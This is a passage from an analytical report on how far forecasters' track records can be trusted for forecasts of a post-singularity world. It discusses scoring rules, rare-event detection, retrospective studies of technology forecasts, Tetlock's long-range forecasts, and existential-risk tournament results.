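She could compare Bob with somebody else. Foster and Vohra point out that proper scoring rules are good for comparing two forecasters, even though they can't certify one alone. Ruth would pass a calibration test and still score worse than Sam. The survey describes a test by Al-Najjar and Weinstein that identifies the informed expert out of two, provided that one of them is informed. If neither is, both may be able to pass a comparative test, and we don't know whether anybody is informed about the world after a singularity.

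Alice could also make Bob hand over his entire theory at the start, including what he would forecast if things went differently. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed a test that an ignorant Bob can't pass in this way. This is a reason to prefer people who commit to many conditional forecasts ("if machines do most AI research by 2030, then...") over those who issue one number at a time. But Bob may reply that he can't say what he will think until he has seen more. Some tests of this kind can also take an extremely long time to expose an ignorant forecaster.

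Even an honest and knowledgeable forecaster's record covers only past events. Foster and Vohra distinguish calibration, which guarantees that forecasts will eventually look consistent with past outcomes, from a stronger property called merging, which guarantees that they will eventually be consistent with future ones. Suppose someone has forecast a 10% chance of an event 10,000 times, and it has happened 1,000 times. Then conditions change and the event starts to happen 90% of the time. After another 100 forecasts of 10%, it has happened about 1,090 times out of 10,100, or 10.8%. The record still looks well calibrated, although the latest forecasts are 80 percentage points too low.

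A forecaster using Foster and Vohra's method would eventually adjust, because outcomes would keep coming in. A single forecast about what follows a singularity gives the forecaster no chance to do so. *The calibration question* (1984) goes further and criticises long-run frequency as irrelevant to evaluating the probability of any particular event. That criticism seems too strong for ordinary questions, which resemble those already settled, but it is much closer to the truth when the next question concerns fundamentally different conditions.

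### Rare events

A good record on everyday questions is also weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate very small probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) imagine that forecaster A puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1% and forecaster B puts it at one in a million. They argue that even if A has the better record, this is no reason to prefer A's forecast, because A might be slightly better calibrated on everyday events while overestimating rare ones by orders of magnitude.

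Narayanan and Kapoor support this with a thought experiment. Forecasters F and G answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%. F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor find that it would take around a hundred million questions under the log score, and a trillion under the Brier score, to have a 95% chance that F gets the better score. They conclude that the systematic overestimation of tail risks (the risks of rare events) is "simply empirically undetectable".

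These order-of-magnitude estimates leave out the constants. Including them gives about two billion and two trillion, which makes Narayanan and Kapoor's case look even stronger. (The arithmetic here and below is this report's, not theirs.) But the numbers are so large mainly because F and G answer different sets of questions, so most of the difference between their scores comes from luck, such as which of them got the easier questions. Under the log score, the difference on a pair of unrelated questions has a standard deviation of about 0.7. If F and G answer the same question, the standard deviation falls to about 0.005, because they give identical forecasts on 99% of questions and the luck cancels out.

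To redo the calculation for shared questions, let ε be G's floor, here 0.01. Averaged over all questions, F's advantage under the log score is about ε²/4 per question, and the variance of that advantage is also about ε²/4. For a 95% chance that F comes out ahead, the average advantage has to be 1.645 times the standard deviation of the mean, so the number of questions is

N ≈ 1.645² × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² ≈ 10.8/ε² ≈ 108,000.

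Under the Brier score, the advantage is about ε³/3 and its variance about ε⁴/3, which gives

N ≈ 8.1/ε² ≈ 81,000.

Both figures assume that the total advantage follows a bell curve, but F gains a little on most of the relevant questions and loses a lot on a few. Allowing for this raises the figures to roughly 140,000 and 100,000, which are still on the order of 100,000 under either rule. The log score is more sensitive to rare events, which makes a large difference when the everyday questions add noise but very little once that noise cancels out.

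Most of those 100,000 questions don't help distinguish F from G, because the two disagree only when the true probability is below 1%. If all the questions had true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%, the required number would fall by a factor of 100, to about 1,080 under the log score and 810 under the Brier score (1,400 and 1,000 with the same correction). Out of 1,000 such questions, about five events would happen, while G's forecasts imply ten.

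Even fewer questions are enough to tell apart two forecasters whose probabilities differ as much as A's and B's. Suppose both answer 300 questions for which the right probability is one in a million. A says 1% every time, B says one in a million, and none of the events happens. That result had a probability of almost 100% under B's forecasts but only 5% under A's.

So the overestimation of rare events is detectable, but someone would have to ask forecasters the same thousand or so questions about very unlikely events, such as whether a particular head of government will die in a given week. That is feasible, since Bosse and colleagues asked language models more questions than that, though not only about rare events.

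Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case still holds. Few existing track records contain close to 1,000 shared questions about rare events, so a good record is still weak evidence of how well somebody forecasts them. The lower the smallest probability a forecaster will give, the more questions it takes to detect that limit. It would take about ten million questions, all with true probabilities below one in a million, to detect somebody who never goes below one in a million. The calculation also assumes that the events are independent, so 1,000 questions that all depend on the same singularity would provide little more evidence than one. And however many forecasts we collect, even a forecaster who has proved reliable about the sudden deaths of politicians may have no special insight into extinction from AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as an event without a reference class.

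Narayanan and Kapoor add that scoring pushes forecasters towards high estimates of tail risks. They argue that because the log score penalizes a mistaken 0% so heavily, a person who is unsure should rationally report the upper end of their range. This is not quite right, as one of their own footnotes implies, because the best report under a proper scoring rule is the mean. Someone who thinks the right probability is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should report about 0.5%. That is half the upper end, but five times the geometric mean of 0.1%, which they might give if asked for a number in the middle.

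## How past technology forecasts have turned out

People who forecast technology decades ahead seldom state a probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. Researchers have instead taken forecasts whose dates have passed, judged which ones came true, and reported a percentage. These studies matter here because a forecast made in 1967 about the year 2000 is about the closest anyone has come to a tested forecast of a very different world. The results range from 14% to 89%, but much of that range comes from how the researchers chose and judged the forecasts.

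### What the graders found

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which lists one hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that eight experts later rated each forecast independently on a five-point scale, where 1 was "Bingo", 2 was "Okay", 3 was "Not Yet", and 4 and 5 were for forecasts that were simply wrong or baffling. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

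*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% of the forecasts passed. The panel that rated them gave high marks to forecasts including cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. It gave its lowest ratings to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap defence against ballistic missiles.

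About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Albright thinks this is because computing was already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters only had to assume that these trends would continue.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar gap. They took 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources from the 1990s, including an adventure novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average grade was 0.76 overall, 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information, such as sensors, and 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles.

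Other researchers have asked whether events happened when forecasters said they would. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it missed the date by no more than 30% of its horizon, the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For example, a 1990 forecast of an event in 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti report that 38% to 39% of the forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those with longer horizons. The predicted dates were too early about as often as too late. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others.

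The grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned a follow-up, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which covers forecasts made at least ten years ahead about technology, the economy, population, energy and the environment. Forecasts that extended trends were more accurate than expert opinion, and forecasts about the economy were the least accurate. Accuracy did not vary with how far ahead the forecasts looked. This finding doesn't really contradict the 14% figure, because Fye and colleagues saw accuracy drop at around ten years, the shortest horizon Mullins covers.

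Forecasts of human-level AI are harder to grade, since a date can't be confirmed until the machine exists. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) instead compared 95 such forecasts with one another. Some experts' dates were fifty years apart, so many of the experts must be badly wrong, whichever date turns out to be right. Experts also gave similar dates to non-experts, with 34% of the 62 expert forecasts placing AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, compared with 39% of the 33 non-expert forecasts. Only 12 of the 55 forecasters whose lifespan Armstrong and Sotala could estimate chose a date within five years of their expected death, which counts against the popular theory that people forecast AI for just before they die.

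By 2012, fifteen of the predicted dates for human-level AI had passed without it being achieved. The failed forecasts were about as long-range as the others, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that newer forecasts may well suffer from the same errors. That suspicion seems reasonable, but the fifteen failures are little more evidence for it than one failure would be, since they all come from the same event not happening.

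| Graders | Forecasts | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations for 2000, listed in 1967 | Average rating by eight experts | About 45% accurate; about 80% in computing and communication |
| Fye and colleagues | 300 technology forecasts | Event within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years; 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 423 forecasts on several subjects, ten or more years ahead | Same 30% rule | Better than an "uninformed guess" at every horizon |
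| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies for 2020 | Grades from ten Army scientists | 76%, 81% or 89%, depending on the measure |
| Armstrong and Sotala | 95 dates for human-level AI | Comparison with each other and with failed dates | Experts indistinguishable from non-experts |

### One forecast, several verdicts

The scores in this table are based on different criteria for a correct forecast, so they don't show that military forecasters are about five times as good as the ones who scored 14%. Suppose somebody said in 1995 that a certain weapon would exist in 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as correct, because they asked whether a system was available by 2020. Under the 30% rule it would be wrong, because the weapon arrived fifteen years early and the rule allows only seven and a half. Kott and Perconti also accepted any system that a developed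 country had tested, put on sale or used experimentally, even if no army had adopted it widely.

Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence on how well long-range forecasting works and learned little from most of the studies. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) lists several obstacles, starting with vague wording. One example is a 1964 forecast that "a central data storage facility with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The obvious candidate is the internet, which has grown steadily since the late 1960s. A judge could call the forecast correct if thousands of users are enough for "wide access", or wrong if it takes billions, since the internet didn't reach its first billion users until about 2005. Another judge could reject the forecast because the internet is not a central facility.

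Precise wording makes a forecast easier to judge, but the verdict may still depend on the rule used. Muehlhauser's example of a forecast that people can clearly judge is one from 1972, that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005. Taken literally, the forecast was wrong. Under the 30% rule it was right, because the rule allows a forecast made 28 years ahead to be off by up to about eight years. Judged by the number rather than the date, it was only 3% too high.

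A good forecast can also count as wrong under the same rule. In 1978, forecasters predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%. Mullins treated this as a forecast of when the figure would first reach about 55%, which happened in 1985. The forecast counted as wrong because it was off by five years and the rule allowed an error of less than four. Another forecast, from 1975, described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. It counted as wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. Open Philanthropy objects to both verdicts in its notes on the study, and the objections seem right.

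Averaging the judges' ratings can also produce strange results. If seven of Albright's eight experts had said "Okay" and one had said "Not Yet", the average would have been 2.125 and the forecast would have failed. If four had said "Bingo" and four "Not Yet", the average would have been exactly 2 and the forecast would have passed, although half the experts thought it hadn't come true. The experts did differ greatly in how many innovations they thought had occurred. Muehlhauser guesses that averaging made little difference overall, but he didn't have the individual ratings to check.

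Kott and Perconti acknowledge that their accuracy figure depends heavily on the measure. The average grade was 76%. They found that 81% of forecasts were at least half true, but this falls to 73% if the seven that were exactly half true are not counted. The 89% is the share of forecasts that pointed to a field where research had advanced and was still attracting investment. A forecast could meet that standard even if nobody had managed to build the system it described.

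They also had to rewrite the forecasts before anyone could grade them. If a source said that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well, they changed this to say that it would be, which probably made some cautious forecasters look worse. They left out statements that were too vague to assess, which probably made the forecasters as a group look better. And they pooled sources that contradicted one another. The novel has an electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship, while another source predicted that no ground or air platform would have one, so at most one of them can be right. The 76% is therefore an average over people who disagreed, and we can't use it to judge how far to trust any one of them.

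Similar choices affect the AI dates. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each forecast to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. "Within thirty years" might mean a range with a midpoint 15 years away, or a deadline 30 years away. Armstrong decided such cases by reading extracts from the original texts. If a forecaster mentioned only superintelligence, or only some partial form of AI, Armstrong used that date unadjusted. These choices are sensible given the messy material, but they make it risky to put much weight on a cluster of forecasts between 16 and 25 years ahead.

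Forecasters who grade themselves can make every grading choice in their own favour. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, probably the best-known forecaster of a singularity, judged 115 of 147 of his forecasts to be correct and 12 more to be essentially correct. By his count, 78% were correct, or 86% including those that were essentially correct.

A forecast can also be clear and still impossible to check. Muehlhauser mentions a 1967 forecast that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and older by 2000. The graders found two sources, but they disagreed substantially, and one covered only people aged 15 and older. Another forecast, from 1980, was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the available figures were for other years.

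Mullins extracted 761 forecasts that seemed specific enough to assess but could check only 435 of them, or 57%, partly for lack of time and partly for lack of information. Suppose 40% of the checked forecasts were right. The true rate for all 761 would be 23% if all the unchecked ones were wrong, and 66% if they were all right. Neither extreme is likely, but the unchecked forecasts are probably not a random sample. People tend to keep good statistics on things that change slowly, such as population, but may stop collecting them, or never start, for things that change a lot.

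One way to deal with vague wording is to name the judges in advance. Open Philanthropy's notes describe a Metaculus question about whether two groups of inventors would produce "fairly convincing evidence" by the end of 2018 that their nuclear devices generated substantial excess heat. The question named two people to decide, and a panel of three physicists in case they disagreed. This turns a vague forecast about physics into a fairly precise one about what certain people will conclude, but the forecaster then has to predict the judges' psychology. The forecaster also has to predict whether the judges will still be willing and able to judge, which is a small risk over a few years but a large one over fifty.

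### Better than what?

Even if everyone agreed on the verdicts, the percentages would mean little unless we knew roughly how hard the forecasts were, just as the scores of Yates's two diagnosticians meant little without their base rates. One of the innovations that Albright's panel rated highest was the use of lasers for several purposes, including measuring, cutting and communication. Nobody asked well-informed people in 1967 how likely they thought that was, so we can't tell whether Kahn and Wiener showed special insight.

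Mullins tried to solve this problem with a "null model", a forecaster who picks dates at random, and found that the real forecasters did better at every horizon. Fye and colleagues also used a null model. Muehlhauser rejects both comparisons, but he explains his reasons only for the follow-up, which took its methods from the earlier study.

His main reason is that many of the forecasts did not predict when something would happen. Some said that something would not happen, such as fusion being a significant source of energy in 2000. Others gave an average growth rate for a whole period. Many of these went into the analysis with an error of zero years, as if the forecaster had named exactly the right date. Dates picked at random are rarely exactly right, so the real forecasters had an advantage unrelated to their skill at predicting when things happen.

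Comparing forecasts with random dates also requires choosing a range to draw the dates from, and that choice seems arbitrary. For an event that happens ten years from now, a guess succeeds under the 30% rule if it falls between about 7.7 and 14.3 years from now. A date picked at random from the next 20 years has a 33% chance of success, while one picked from the next 50 years has a 13% chance. A forecaster who succeeds 20% of the time is therefore worse than random if the range is 20 years and better than random if it is 50.

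Muehlhauser suggests better comparisons, such as a poll of broadly educated people at the time of the forecast or a simple continuation of the existing trend. Random guessing works as a baseline only if the question has a fixed list of answers, as in Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, because a guesser's chance of being right is then known. People who made lists of future inventions rarely framed their predictions as questions with fixed answers.

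Most of these forecasters also didn't state their confidence, which matters because someone who gets 45% of forecasts right is well calibrated if they claimed to be 45% sure, but overconfident if they claimed to be 90% sure. Kahn and Wiener are a partial exception. They wrote that somebody responsible could argue for a "great likelihood" of each of the hundred innovations on their main list, and that they would probably agree in 90% to 95% of cases. They also listed 25 less likely innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five (odds from 1:5 to 5:1, or probabilities from about 17% to 83%). Muehlhauser infers that they must have put the innovations on the main list above 83%.

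If Kahn and Wiener had given each of the hundred forecasts a probability of 83% and 45 came true, their average Brier score would be about 0.39. At 90% it would be 0.45. Somebody who knew nothing and said 50% every time would have scored better, at 0.25. So unless this reading of their words is badly off, Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They also wrote that they weren't trying to predict "any particular aspect" of the future, but Muehlhauser takes this to apply to their broad scenarios, not to the list. A single large mistake, such as expecting every field to advance as fast as computing, may have caused all 55 misses.

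These results are harder to interpret because the forecasters had weak incentives to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check the forecasts, and many long-range forecasting exercises seem to have had no concrete plan for checking. The forecasters may have been writing to stimulate discussion or, in the case of the novel, to entertain. Their results could therefore understate how accurate people can be when they try hard.

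For similar reasons, we should be careful with the finding that forecasts based on trends beat expert opinion. Nobody assigned the methods at random, so the people who extended trends may have had easier subjects. There is stronger evidence that forecasts about computing were more accurate than those about other fields. This pattern appears in three separate sets of forecasts, with different judges and tests, and the graders of each set applied the same standard to every field. Kott and Perconti calculated that a gap as large as the one they found would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.004, or 0.035 if forecasts that were exactly half true count as wrong).

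### Technologies, dates and effects

Forecasters of radical change may name a technology, say when it will arrive, and describe what it will do to society. They have been right most often about the technology, partly because nobody can be right about when an invention will arrive if it never does. But the difference also seems large. Of Kott and Perconti's 81 forecasts, 72 pointed to a field where research made real progress, while 59 were more than half true by the time the scientists graded them. The 14% success rate for dates more than ten years ahead, even with a generous margin, suggests that timing is much harder.

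The best evidence on social effects is much older. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared forecasts by Americans with what happened later. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and forecasts about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than forecasts about the technology itself. Both kinds were graded in the same study, so differences between graders are a less likely explanation for the gap. None of these studies directly compares forecasts of effects with forecasts of dates, so it isn't clear which are harder to get right.

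Wise also found that technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that specialists in the relevant field did no better than anyone else. In this record, forecasts that things would stay the same failed about as often as forecasts of change, which weakens the case for dismissing claims of radical change on the grounds that such claims usually fail.

All of these hit rates leave out the technologies that nobody forecast, so a high hit rate doesn't show that the forecaster had a good picture of the future. If a forecaster names ten inventions and all ten arrive, the hit rate is 100% even if an eleventh changed the world more than those ten combined. Kott and Perconti call this omission a profound limitation of their own study, since failing to foresee a weapon that an enemy builds is as serious as expecting one that never appears.

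The success of computing forecasts is also less encouraging for claims about a singularity than it looks. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that comes from "grind", meaning a lot of hard work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. They think people predict grind quite well, and offer Moore's law as perhaps the purest example, because the efforts of many engineers average out to fairly regular growth. Insight is much harder to predict. Mathematicians rarely say when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century conjecture, even though they know exactly what needs proving.

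Forecasters may be able to predict when greater-than-human intelligence will arrive by extending a trend, as people in 1967 could for computers, if it requires only more of the same work. But if it requires ideas that nobody has had yet, the record on computing gives little reason to trust the predicted date. Vinge's claim is about the period after it arrives, when he expects the old trends to stop holding. Forecasts of how people will live then are forecasts of social effects, and they lack the steady trends that seem to have made the best technology forecasts possible.

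## Whether accuracy carries over to longer horizons and changed conditions

When we trust a forecaster because of their track record, we infer that someone who was right about questions we could check is probably right about one we can't. People choose doctors and financial advisers this way, and it often works. Whether it works for forecasts of a transformed world depends on how similar questions about that world are to the ones we could check.

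### Why the questions must overlap

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record of predicting elections who announces, without giving evidence, that aliens will land on Earth within a year. The record shouldn't change our minds about aliens, because skill at forecasting elections probably doesn't extend to forecasting alien landings. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same is true of forecasting extinction from AI.

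The alien example makes the inference look worse than it is, since the claim is absurd to begin with. Suppose instead that two people estimate the risk that an unfamiliar disease will spread, and the one with the better record on elections says 1% while the other says 10%. It seems reasonable to lean slightly towards 1%, because habits of thought may carry over even though knowledge of voters is useless here. Tetlock and colleagues cite research on shorter horizons in which better forecasters followed Bayes' rule more closely when revising their beliefs and distinguished more degrees of uncertainty. But good habits don't help much if there is little evidence to apply them to.

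Narayanan and Kapoor treat the similarity between past and future events as a matter of degree. Past coin tosses are a very good guide to the next one. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses, and that is good enough for its purposes. Narayanan and Kapoor consider wars and revolutions harder to forecast, and extinction from AI far harder still. But they accept that someone who has accurately predicted when AI systems would reach earlier milestones will probably predict the next ones well too.

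This concession matters because an unprecedented event can have precursors that people can forecast and check. Whether AI wipes out humanity depends partly on how quickly AI improves, how often it causes serious accidents and how governments respond. Someone who is repeatedly surprised by the pace of progress probably has a poor model of it, which is a reason to discount their opinion about where that progress leads.

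Precursors also put limits on what a forecaster can consistently believe. If X is extinction from AI and C is some earlier event, the rules of probability require that

P(X given C) ≤ P(X) / P(C).

For example, someone might give extinction a probability of one in a million and give 1% to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid for a day. This implies that their probability of extinction after such an attack should be at most one in 10,000. If they say the attack would raise it well above that, at least one of their numbers is wrong, and we can tell them so without waiting to see what happens.

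To help us choose between two forecasters, though, a precursor has to be something they disagree about. When an event settles, the odds that A's view is right rather than B's change by the ratio of the probabilities that the two gave to what happened:

new odds = old odds × (A's probability / B's probability).

If A gave an event a 60% chance, B gave it 20%, and it happens, the odds in A's favour triple. If both said 30%, the odds do not change, even if A thinks humanity is very likely to die out and B thinks the idea is silly. So a useful question has to be closely connected to the long-run outcome, divide the people who disagree about that outcome, and settle soon. Such questions are hard to find. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the field as having "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

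### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

Risk analysts sometimes turn the inference into a formula when they combine conflicting expert opinions. In Roger Cooke's classical model, experts first answer "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. In the expert's judgment, the truth should have a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle value and a 95% chance of being below the high value.

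The analyst then counts how often the truth actually fell into each range. If pᵢ are the stated probabilities (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05) and sᵢ are the observed fractions over N seeds, the mismatch between them is

I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

The calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × I. This is roughly the probability that an expert whose ranges were right would do at least this badly through bad luck. The expert's weight is

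weight = calibration score × information score,

where the information score is higher for narrower ranges. An expert whose calibration score is below a chosen cutoff gets no weight at all.

Suppose Anna and Ben each answer ten seed questions. The truth falls below Anna's low value once, above her high value once, and into each middle range four times. Her mismatch is 0.044 and her calibration score is about 0.83. Ben's ranges are too narrow, so the truth falls below them three times, above them three times, and into each middle range twice. His mismatch is 0.75 and his calibration score is about 0.002. The chi-squared approximation is rough with only ten seeds. Even if Ben's information score were three times Anna's, his weight would be less than a hundredth of hers.

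Analysts can cross-validate the weights by calculating them from some of the seeds and checking how well the weighted answers do on the rest. This tests whether accuracy carries over from one seed to another, but not whether it carries over to the target question, because nobody knows the answer to that question yet. An analyst could use seeds about last year's computer chip production to weight forecasts of what humans will be doing in 2100, and the formula would produce weights whether or not the seeds were related to the target.

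### Forecasts that took 25 years to settle

The forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that Tetlock and colleagues scored in 2022 are a more direct test because they had much longer horizons than those in most forecasting studies. Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 did in 1997. Besides answering the questions about new nuclear powers, the 1997 group estimated which countries' borders would change through secession, war or negotiation within 5, 10 and 25 years. Forecasters counted as experts if they said they specialised in the subject. Four people in 1988 and 11 in 1997 were experts on nuclear proliferation, and nine in 1997 were experts on borders.

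The table compares their Brier scores with those of a hypothetical forecaster who knew in advance how many of the listed changes would happen within each period, but not which ones. No real person could have known the number, so the comparison is demanding.

| Horizon | Proliferation: experts | Proliferation: non-experts | Proliferation: base rate | Borders: experts | Borders: non-experts | Borders: base rate |
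|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

On proliferation, experts had an average Brier score of 0.034 across all horizons, compared with 0.057 for non-experts. Both groups were almost perfectly calibrated, and nearly all of the gap came from discrimination. Over 25 years, experts gave an average of 72% to the changes in nuclear status that happened and 9% to those that didn't, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. When experts gave a change more than 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts, so they weren't simply predicting proliferation everywhere.

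Expertise made no detectable difference to forecasts about borders, where experts scored 0.097 and non-experts 0.092. Error also grew with the horizon 2.5 times as fast as it did for proliferation. Tetlock and colleagues find it plausible that the difference between the two topics reflects the state of knowledge in each field, since the engineering needed for a bomb is much better understood than the politics that changes borders. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the following year, and North Korea did so nine years later. Such success seems to depend on knowing how a particular process works and on that process continuing to work the same way.

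Error grew partly because more things change in 25 years than in five, which makes the questions harder for everybody. Comparing forecasters with the base rate corrects for this. On borders, forecasters beat the base rate by about a third at five years but only by about an eighth at 25. The proliferation experts still beat it by about half at 25 years. These fractions are approximate because they come from rounded scores. Skill therefore seems to have faded on borders but lasted on proliferation.

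This is good evidence that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but it is weaker than the statistics make it look. Only three countries changed their nuclear status, and Pakistan tested its weapons in response to India's tests, or at least straight after them. Tetlock and colleagues compared experts with non-experts on 126 combinations of country, year and horizon, and found a difference that would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001). But these combinations overlap heavily, and Pakistan alone accounts for six of them. Someone who was right about South Asia and North Korea would score extremely well, and it's hard to say how many separate insights that took.

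Tetlock and colleagues asked about things that change slowly to give forecasters a reasonable chance, and they concede that whatever predictability they found came from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The samples were small and the forecasters worked in a hurry.

The answer scale was also crude. Forecasters could only choose multiples of 10%, and the researchers told them to round down to zero if they thought the probability was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of the answers were zero. This hardly affects the Brier scores, but nobody can tell from these data whether a forecaster could distinguish a 4% risk from a one-in-a-million risk. Most disagreement about the risk of extinction is over differences within that range.

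A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance in the first five years, and thinks the risk will stay constant, should give it 1 − 0.9² = 19% over ten years and 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% over 25. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their estimates too little for the longer periods. The proliferation experts came closest to the formula, and they were also the most accurate. If forecasters whose estimates fit the formula are generally more accurate at long range, we could identify accurate forecasters without waiting for outcomes. So far, though, this pattern appears in one group of experts, and the formula is only correct if the annual risk stays the same, which it wouldn't in a new regime.

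Tetlock and colleagues also extended their results beyond 25 years by fitting a curve to the growth in error. On this curve, just after the 50-year mark, border forecasts become no better than saying 50% every time, while the proliferation experts still do much better than that after a century. This shouldn't reassure anyone about the distant future, because the curve is based on three horizons and assumes that past conditions will continue. Tetlock and colleagues warn that such projections are likely to fail if events suddenly become more frequent than they used to be.

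### One history, one ranking

The 1997 group also estimated the probability of nuclear war, and their answers show how easily a change in conditions could reverse a ranking of forecasters. Proliferation experts gave average probabilities of 5% for a war within ten years and 11% for one within 25 years, while non-experts gave 13% and 18%. The experts scored better because no war happened.

Tetlock and colleagues then asked how everybody would have scored if history had gone differently. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the experts' average Brier score would have been 0.85 and the non-experts' 0.73. The experts would have come out worse, even though their forecasts and reasoning would have been the same. Whenever experts consider a disaster less likely than other people do, its occurrence would hurt their scores more. But if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons between 2008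 and 2022, the experts' advantage on the proliferation questions would have grown slightly.

Since history happens only once, we can't tell which group had the better estimate of the risk of war. As Tetlock and colleagues point out, the true risk might have been 5% a year, in which case we were lucky, or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear war is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. If the risk was negligible, that chance is close to 100%, so the absence of a nuclear war favours the lower estimate by less than four to one.

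Trusting the experts completely would do little to reduce our uncertainty here, because experts and non-experts gave almost the same answers for the longer periods. Experts put the chance of nuclear war at 29% over 50 years and 40% over 100 years, while non-experts put it at 30% and 42%.

In Tetlock and colleagues' discussion, the optimists about long-range forecasting make a good case that ignoring the best forecasters' track records amounts to being certain that a sudden break has left us nothing to learn from the past. If there is a 30% chance of such a break by 2050, there is a 70% chance that the forecasters' skill still counts for something, so it would be foolish to ignore it.

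But the reply only helps with forecasts that don't assume a singularity. "Will average incomes double by 2050?" covers futures with and without one, and skill in ordinary conditions is relevant to those without. "If there is a singularity, what will incomes be ten years later?" covers only futures with one. If Vinge is right that earlier models become unusable, the 70% no longer applies, and a record from before the singularity is relevant only through whatever stays the same afterward.

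### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to connect short-run accuracy with beliefs about humanity's long-run future began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people from June to October. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. The rest were superforecasters, people selected for their high accuracy in earlier tournaments, where most questions covered about a year or less.

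Participants forecast events ranging from the next few years to 2100 and explained their reasoning. The organisers paid them for both accuracy and persuading others. For questions that won't be resolved for decades, the organisers rewarded participants for accurately predicting each other's forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, compared with 1% for the median superforecaster. The gap between the groups, in percentage points, was widest on AI. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more.

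Few forecasters changed their minds after four months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people who were very worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. The researchers interpret this as a sign that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when events are less likely to prove them wrong soon. But the two groups may sincerely have similar models of the next three years and different models of the next eighty. Either way, the people who disagreed most about extinction often agreed on the questions that would be resolved first. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes significantly more agreement about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk, although there was still a noticeable spread.

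By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the probabilities both groups had given to four AI results that occurred. Three were language model scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The fourth was a gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

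| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

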